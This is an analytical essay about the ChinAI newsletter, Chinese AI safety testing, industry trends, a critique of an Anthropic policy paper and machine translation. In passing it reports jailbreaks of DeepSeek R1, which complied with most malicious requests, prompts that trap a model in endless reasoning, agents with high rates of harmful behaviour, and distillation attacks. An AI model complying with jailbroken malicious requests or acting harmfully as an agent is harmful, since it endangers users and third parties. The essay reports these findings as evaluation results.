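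- Researchers at Peking University found that the prompt "The distance between two paths in a tree" could send R1 into a chain of reasoning that it never finished. Random garbled characters could do the same.

Hallucination was also common. In the CAICT governance report that readers had voted for, all fifteen models in one evaluation had hallucination rates above 10 percent. Ding was more struck by how closely the report's four authors, whose affiliations included two government ministries, followed foreign work. They cited Stanford's AI Index and a German research centre's paper on jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). They also listed "value alignment lapses" among the unknown risks of more capable models.

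CAICT has since widened its tests. For 2026 it invited companies to register models and products in five categories, including AI smartphones and platforms for developing large models, and promised to issue certificates and publish the results. In the second quarter it also tested agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. According to a short preview in ChinAI, the content the agents produced was generally under control apart from some hallucination, but they had high rates of harmful behaviour in other areas. The preview gives no figures for these results or for the number of agents tested.

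CAICT regularly tests models for safety and reports poor results, which disproves the idea that nobody in China does such testing. The tests probably put little pressure on any particular company, though. Firms choose whether to register, and CAICT has left names out of most of its results, so customers often cannot tell which model to avoid. The word *anquan* covers content and cybersecurity as well as machines escaping human control, and much of the work concerns the first two. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whose interview ChinAI recommended, has explained that Chinese rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

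American testers have identified the models they tested. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that an updated version of R1 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites this result and adds that only three of thirteen top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. Anthropic competes with those labs, but its complaint about disclosure is consistent with what Ding found in CAICT's reports.

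### Start-ups, computing power and robots

China's trade press was often more critical of the country's AI industry than foreign reporters were. In autumn 2025 ChinAI translated an article from a branch of the technology outlet TMTpost, which had interviewed twelve developers, seven investors and five moderators of AI communities. They broadly agreed that neither consumers nor businesses in China would pay for AI software. Businesses could hire people cheaply, and most industries had not digitised enough of their work for productivity software to help. The article put the average annual procurement budget of a North American business at nearly ten times that of a Chinese one.

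Many developers therefore sold abroad. The video tool Kling AI earned 70 percent of its $100 million in annual revenue overseas, and one developer advised colleagues to move everyone to Singapore if all else failed. Interviews with two dozen insiders can't measure a whole market, and this was also the article with the wildly wrong funding total. But its main claim has held up fairly well. When ByteDance introduced paid tiers for its chatbot Doubao in 2026, monthly users fell by 6 million, though ChinAI noted that some remaining users wanted the price to go up.

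ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review* examined foreign and Chinese articles from early 2025 that described Chinese hospitals, local governments and the military rapidly adopting DeepSeek's models. Ding pointed out that few people had asked how they did it. They often used an "all-in-one machine", a server that came with a DeepSeek model already installed. According to Leiphone, the boom lasted four months. Some machines ran only distilled models, smaller copies trained on a larger model's outputs, and owners had trouble updating the software without buying new hardware. Many buyers had mainly wanted good publicity, while others gave up because they lacked the skills to maintain the system.

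The machines are evidence that access to a good model doesn't guarantee lasting use. DeepSeek's models were good and anyone could download them, but the institutions that bought the machines still had to hire people, change routines and keep the systems running. A count of purchases in spring 2025 would have suggested rapid diffusion, even though the machines often saw little lasting use.

Leiphone also described fraud in the business of leasing computing power. Several cloud providers would split a project, and one that did 20 percent of the work would claim all the revenue to push up its share price. A group of new Chinese chip companies were going public to compete with Nvidia, but they were aiming at its 4090, a chip used to run models, rather than the advanced chips used to train them.

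The start-up founders and investors had been much more hopeful about hardware, where China has strong supply chains, but by 2026 ChinAI was running sceptical articles about that too. Ding included overhyped "embodied AI", mostly robots, in an April issue of industry gossip. In *China's Overhyped Embodied AI Sector*, Ding (2026) then translated a long investigation by the business outlet *LatePost*. He dedicated the issue, which came out the week after the robot maker Unitree listed its shares in Shanghai, to the man who comes to all his talks on China's slow diffusion of AI and asks about its lead in robots. Some Chinese companion robots, a different product, were having trouble keeping customers, and ChinAI reported return rates approaching 30 percent for a few.

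### Anthropic's two scenarios

In May 2026 Ding took a week off from translating to write an attack on a policy paper about competition between the United States and China, which Anthropic had published on 14 May. The paper begins with computing power, or compute, which Anthropic regards as the most important ingredient of advanced AI. Democracies have far more of it, and one analysis the paper cites expected Huawei to produce only 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chinese labs had nevertheless stayed within months of American ones. Anthropic attributes this to their talent, but also to smuggled chips, data centres outside China, and "distillation attacks", in which a lab uses thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect an American model's outputs and train its own model on them.

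In Anthropic's first scenario for 2028, the US government has closed these loopholes, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the second, the loopholes remain open, China is nearly level, and Beijing has made up for the small remaining gap by adopting AI faster. Anthropic fears this because authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI might remove that need. It also argues that a close race would tempt companies and governments on both sides to skimp on safety. It asks for tighter chip controls, action against distillation and support for American AI exports, and it wants them soon because AI is already speeding up the development of better AI.

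Ding, a regular churchgoer, compared all this to religious dogma and listed seven assumptions that he thought Anthropic had not justified. The first was the timeline. Amodei had predicted 2026 or 2027, the date was now 2028, and Ding expected a paper the following year to move it to 2030. This criticism is a little unfair, since Anthropic wrote that it expects transformative AI "to have arrived" by 2028, which allows for an earlier arrival. Ding was right that the date matters for policy. Chip controls slow China down now but may push it to build a chip industry that future controls can't reach. He argued that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, that risk grows and the benefit of the controls shrinks. Anthropic addresses this worry in its paper, where it finds little evidence that Chinese chipmakers will challenge the American and allied lead.

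His main objection was about how AI spreads. Anthropic had written that a government could field a new military capability, such as autonomous targeting, in "weeks, not years". For his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Ding had studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, and found that all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity, for example, changed armed forces over decades, and mostly through communications, transport and logistics rather than spectacular weapons. He also denied that China would be better at adoption. China has large cloud providers such as Alibaba Cloud, but according to ChinAI, the share of Chinese businesses that use cloud computing is half the American share.

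Ding considered whether AI might break the pattern by improving itself. He discussed an experiment in which three OpenAI engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and their main job became designing environments and feedback for the agents. Ding reasoned that if three engineers had to reorganise their work this much, a whole economy or military would take far longer to do so. The example can also be used to argue against him, because the engineers did build the product and software companies can copy one another quickly.

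Ding objected that the two scenarios leave nothing in between. China could keep pace in AI without spreading repression around the world, just as the internet spread without bringing democracy everywhere. There also aren't two separate national systems to choose from. For example, Perplexity, an American start-up, lets its subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic called its scenarios hypothetical and wrote that the competition has no finish line, but it presents its policies as the way to reach the first scenario and avoid the second, so a likely third outcome would weaken its case.

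Anthropic had warned that if a Chinese lab had been first to build a model like its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first access. In the footnotes, Ding granted the claim "some validity", because Chinese rules on reporting vulnerabilities might apply to such a lab. He was less sure that a large American lead would make AI safer, and he thought tighter chip controls would undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic said it wanted.

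One reader, who had learned a lot from Ding's book, replied that the issue did not take seriously the chance that AI would improve massively in a short time. The reader wrote that, apart from one sentence, Ding had dismissed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Ding was no more receptive by August, when he joked that people who had been "all in on AI 2027", a well-known forecast, had moved on to 2028 and would soon switch to 2030.

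The reader has a point about capability. Anthropic says developers increasingly use AI to help train new models, an early form of the process Ding had discussed so briefly. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in saying that progress is fast, but Ding did not dispute that developers work this way.

Faster progress in AI models would not by itself refute Ding's argument about diffusion, because his historical cases concern what happens once a technology works. Anthropic cited a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks, as evidence that armed forces can field new AI that quickly. Ding replied in a ChinAI footnote that people had overhyped AI in drones and that developers had many problems to fix before armies could use such drones at scale.

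How soon a better model matters depends on the use. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. They could do this within weeks because they controlled the code. Anthropic's timeline is therefore most plausible for cyber operations. A hospital or an army has to retrain staff and rewrite procedures before a better model makes much difference, as the buyers of DeepSeek's all-in-one machines discovered. More capable AI might eventually do some of that work too, and then the decades electricity took to spread would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

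## Who reads ChinAI, how they use it, and its limits as a source

### Subscribers

Ding has testified twice before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, and both times his biography included a subscriber count. The count was more than 4,000 in June 2019, when the newsletter was a little over a year old, and more than 12,000 by February 2023, according to USCC's *Jeffrey Ding* (2023). In the newsletter itself, Ding reported over 100 paying subscribers in late 2019 and 10,000 subscribers in 2022, of whom more than 180 paid. The highest figure, more than 14,000, comes from an undated biography at the online magazine ChinaFile.

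Only about 2 percent of subscribers paid in 2022, which is unsurprising since everyone gets the same content. Two years later, ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?* mentioned "a bit of a lull in paid subscriptions". All these figures count everyone who signed up, including some who will never open the emails.

According to the two later biographies, the subscribers include "the field's leading policymakers, scholars, and journalists". Ding presumably supplied this description, which includes no names. The likes on his archive page are firmer evidence of what readers respond to. In early June 2026, his attack on Anthropic's policy paper had 68 likes, and none of the other eleven recent issues, most of which introduced Chinese texts, had more than 28.

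### Citations

A search for citations of ChinAI also turns up a separate project of the same name that belonged to the think tank MacroPolo. Some writers cite Ding's academic work instead of the newsletter. Stefan Torges, for example, compared AI research in the United States, China and Europe using a framework for assessing national AI capabilities from Ding's 2019 testimony, rather than a translation, as ChinAI noted at the time. According to Ding's biographies, *The Washington Post* and the *Financial Times* have cited his work, but it is unclear whether they cited the newsletter.

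Reading lists are the best evidence that specialists use the translations. *Syllabus* (Ding, Fischer and colleagues, 2020), GovAI's reading list on China and AI, puts ChinAI first among the sources to follow regularly. It cites four issues by number, including one on AI companies' part in policing Xinjiang and one on a data leak at the surveillance firm SenseNets. It also links to both the Chinese original and ChinAI's translation of two other texts, a *GQ China* article about people who label data for a living and an essay on AI and international relations by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. Anyone who reads Chinese can therefore check the English. But Ding was one of the syllabus's four compilers, so it is not independent evidence of ChinAI's value.

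Wagner, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *China x AI Reference list*, cite at least five issues of ChinAI and several of Ding's research papers. One of those issues contains a translated interview with Zeng Yi, who later co-wrote the survey on strong AI. Zeng gave the interview in Chinese in 2019 about the Beijing AI Principles, an ethics statement from the Beijing Academy of AI. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), translated it, and Ding published her version under a headline about value alignment being AI's biggest challenge. Wagner and colleagues list it among their primary sources on AI ethics and warn readers not to confuse the Beijing principles with the similar "Governance Principles" that a government expert committee issued the same year.

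The citations may be well deserved, but most come from a small circle of people who already had ties to Ding's work. Saad Siddiqui, one of the list's compilers, wrote one of the ChinAI issues on the list, about changes to an expert draft of a Chinese AI law, and co-wrote another about a security standard for generative AI. Ding commented on drafts of the list and had recommended its first edition in ChinAI in 2024. Brian Tse, who compiled the GovAI syllabus with Ding, runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, and Gabriel Wagner writes for its newsletter.

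The columnist in The Hindu who took China's computing figures from Ding's translation of a CAICT white paper seems to have been an outsider. TechNode also brought Ding new readers when it reprinted *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019), which was his own review of the year and not a translation.

Organisations value a mention in the newsletter. CSET's *ChinAI #203* (2022), an entry on the center's news page, records that Ding called CSET's report on China's AI workforce a "should-read". In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI (2024) named him among the experts who had recommended its previous report, and also listed organisations it had briefed, such as Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. In both cases Ding was referring his readers to research in English, which is useful to them but different from translating.

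### One editor's choices

Ding translates what interests him and what he has time for, and readers can't see most of what he leaves out. His choices also change. In 2025, ChinAI's *New-type AI Storage Research Report* opened by acknowledging that the newsletter "used to be built on white papers and research reports" but had not examined one closely for fourteen months. Someone who counted issues by type might conclude that Chinese think tanks were publishing less about AI, when Ding had changed what he selected.

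A ChinAI issue is evidence that someone in China made a particular argument in a particular place, but the newsletter can't support the kind of count that would show a trend. Concordia AI has done such a count for papers on the safety of the most advanced AI, including only those with substantial contributions from Chinese authors. It found nearly 15 a month over the six months to May 2024, compared with 6 a month over the previous seven months. One can argue with its published criteria, but the count is evidence of a trend.

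How much weight an argument deserves depends partly on where it was published. When readers voted in May 2026, their options included CAICT's latest safety results, an instalment of a Leiphone series posted on Zhihu, and a commentary on a blocked acquisition from *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. The commentary is good evidence of the official line, but not of whether blocking the acquisition was wise. Ding's source notes give readers some help in making such distinctions. Issue 365, for example, describes Naojiti as a technology media platform in Tianjin whose analysis of liquid cooling in data centres had appeared in ChinAI before, but readers still don't know how carefully Naojiti checks its facts.

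Censorship affects all these sources, though it allows a good deal of criticism. In November 2022, while China still had strict pandemic controls, Ding ran a critique of health codes, the phone apps that governed people's movements. In May 2026 he translated a lecturer's account of teaching under AI cameras. Other subjects are far more dangerous for a Chinese writer. The articles about Megvii and Bitmain in Xinjiang described what the companies hoped to do there, and no critic could have published a frank reply in China. A lack of ChinAI coverage of such a subject therefore doesn't mean that Chinese people have no views on it.

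Readers who stop at the email see only part of each text. Wagner and colleagues count 2 pages in one issue about Alibaba and CAICT researchers' views on AI governance, and 10 in the full translation. They count 2 pages in the issue on the Zeng interview and 5 in its full translation. People who listen to Ding's podcast feed may get a little less than email readers. An AI voice reads a typical issue in six to nine minutes, and the narrations of issues 355 and 357 each left out a footnote. Ding sometimes puts his caveats in footnotes, as he did in the Anthropic issue.

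Wagner and colleagues include Ding's 2025 issue on three safety benchmarks in their list of recommendations, but Ding withdrew its conclusion about CAICT in a different issue, so a reader who finds the original through the list could easily miss the correction.

In 2022, Ding worried about newsletters with one dominant voice. He admitted in ChinAI that "what is a newsletter for?" was not a simple question and hoped to be better at grappling with it by the fifth year. In 2024, he compared ChinAI to a hole-in-the-wall noodle shop that the locals swear by and asked readers to keep reminding him not to let it get too big.

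Ding's way of running the newsletter partly addresses this worry. Readers can overrule him by vote, but only among ten articles he picked. Contributors have more freedom. In the 2019 issue on the Beijing Academy of AI, the anonymous contributor called the academy's work "ambitious and wide-ranging", and Ding's more cynical view appeared below, so readers could compare the two. But Ding decides whose work to publish, so readers who want a different editor's judgement need other sources.

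### Machine translation

Anyone can now paste a Chinese article into a chatbot and get readable English in seconds. To explore whether this makes translators unnecessary, Ding translated an op-ed in 2024 from FT Chinese, the *Financial Times*'s Chinese-language site. The writer, who translates from English into Chinese, thought ChatGPT's raw translations were no better than Google Translate's, but found it more useful as a consultant. When she understood an English phrase but couldn't find natural Chinese for it, she used to call her sister, who studies Chinese linguistics. Now she could ask ChatGPT at any hour.

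Her main example came from an online argument about whether growing up with two languages delays a child's speech. Someone who believed it does posted the abstract of an academic paper, which began "There was limited evidence to suggest that" bilingual children develop speech more slowly. The poster took this to mean there was some evidence, though not much, and Google Translate and ChatGPT translated it that way too. The translator explained that in an academic abstract, the phrase means the evidence is too scarce and unreliable to support the conclusion. The Chinese was smooth and the individual words were defensible, so nothing would have alerted a reader to the mistake.

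The phrase also means different things in different contexts, so a translator has to know which convention an author is following. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, uses "limited evidence" as a formal grade for a link that is credible but unproven, and the machines' version would have been closer there.

In her other example, a poem, she asked ChatGPT for a Chinese word that meant repetition or imitation and rhymed with *yin*. None of its first six suggestions rhymed, and each of the next seven had either the right sound or the right meaning, but not both. She changed the rhyme scheme and finished the poem herself.

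Those models date from early 2024, and AI has improved so much since then that a current model might well handle both examples, although the improvement is harder to measure for Chinese policy papers and trade articles in particular. Other translators' use of machine translation is a useful sign of this progress. In January 2025, Schneider, Zhang and colleagues published *DeepSeek* (2025), notes from a closed-door meeting of Chinese AI researchers and investors, for ChinaTalk. They left points 18 to 48, a long technical discussion, to machine translation and told readers so.

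English readers need more than good wording. Wagner and colleagues call machine translation useful but warn that it won't reveal the significance of an official's choice of words, which can depend on party-state ideology. They add that the Chinese government's own English versions sometimes differ meaningfully from the Chinese.

Even an accurate translation may not show what a political slogan means. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping endorsed "open source and openness" (开源开放). Newspapers such as *The Wall Street Journal* translated the words correctly but took him to be backing open-source AI models. In *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, the analyst Alex Colville traced the slogan to China's first official AI policy document, from 2017, where it seems to mean sharing any research or technology that could help China's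 AI development. Xinhua, the state news agency, had applied it to chip architecture in March. Colville concluded that Xi had left himself room to keep the most advanced models closed.

The word *anquan* poses a similar problem because it can mean "safety" or "security". Ding and Concordia AI both write "safety/security" where the meaning is unclear. Readers can't see the ambiguity when software chooses one word.

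AI models can also do some of this explaining if a reader knows what to ask. Finding the articles may be harder to automate. According to an article previewed in issue 365, much of the Chinese web is inside "walled garden" apps, cut off from the wider internet. Ding has been reading WeChat accounts for ChinAI since 2018 and has learned which ones to take seriously. As machine translation improves, his selection of articles will probably become the main reason to subscribe, and its quirks will matter more.

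### Other ways to follow Chinese AI in English

Readers who want more than Ding's selection can turn to other sources, including ChinaTalk and *AI Under Heaven*. ChinaTalk is much larger. According to its *Our Year in Review* (2025), it grew by 60 percent in 2025 to 65,000 subscribers and published over 150 newsletter editions and about a hundred podcasts. It covers elite politics, export controls and defence as well as AI, largely through interviews and its own analysis. *AI Under Heaven*, which began in July 2026, is also mainly analysis. In it, Colville ends most items with a short "So What?" about China's strategy, whereas Ding spends most of an issue on what the Chinese author wrote.

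Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* follows safety policy more closely than ChinAI does. Its 31st brief, in late October 2026, explained China's new export controls on AI, and one in September covered the Chinese regulator's warnings about loss of control and biological risks. Concordia also evaluates models and hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference, so it takes part in the field it reports on.

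For laws and official plans, DigiChina, now at Stanford, is usually a better place to start. The 2020 GovAI syllabus listed seven official documents and white papers, four of them in DigiChina's translation and one in ChinAI's. DigiChina lists Ding as a contributor. It also publishes analysis alongside its translations; *Beyond DeepSeek*, for example, introduces an issue brief on four families of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

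Scout, a search tool from Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), covers more articles than ChinAI in much less depth. Users can browse Chinese technology news by topic or set up email alerts. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a selection of editors' picks from about ten weeks, has 29 one-sentence summaries, each with its source and date. Fourteen come from a single electronics site, EEFocus, so Scout has its own bias. One-sentence summaries also leave little room for caveats. Ding devoted a whole issue to the release of DeepSeek's V4, which Scout covered in one sentence. According to that summary, V4 matches GPT-5.5 on many tasks at a cost hundreds of times lower. The summary doesn't mention that V4's own developers had conceded that it lags behind the best models.
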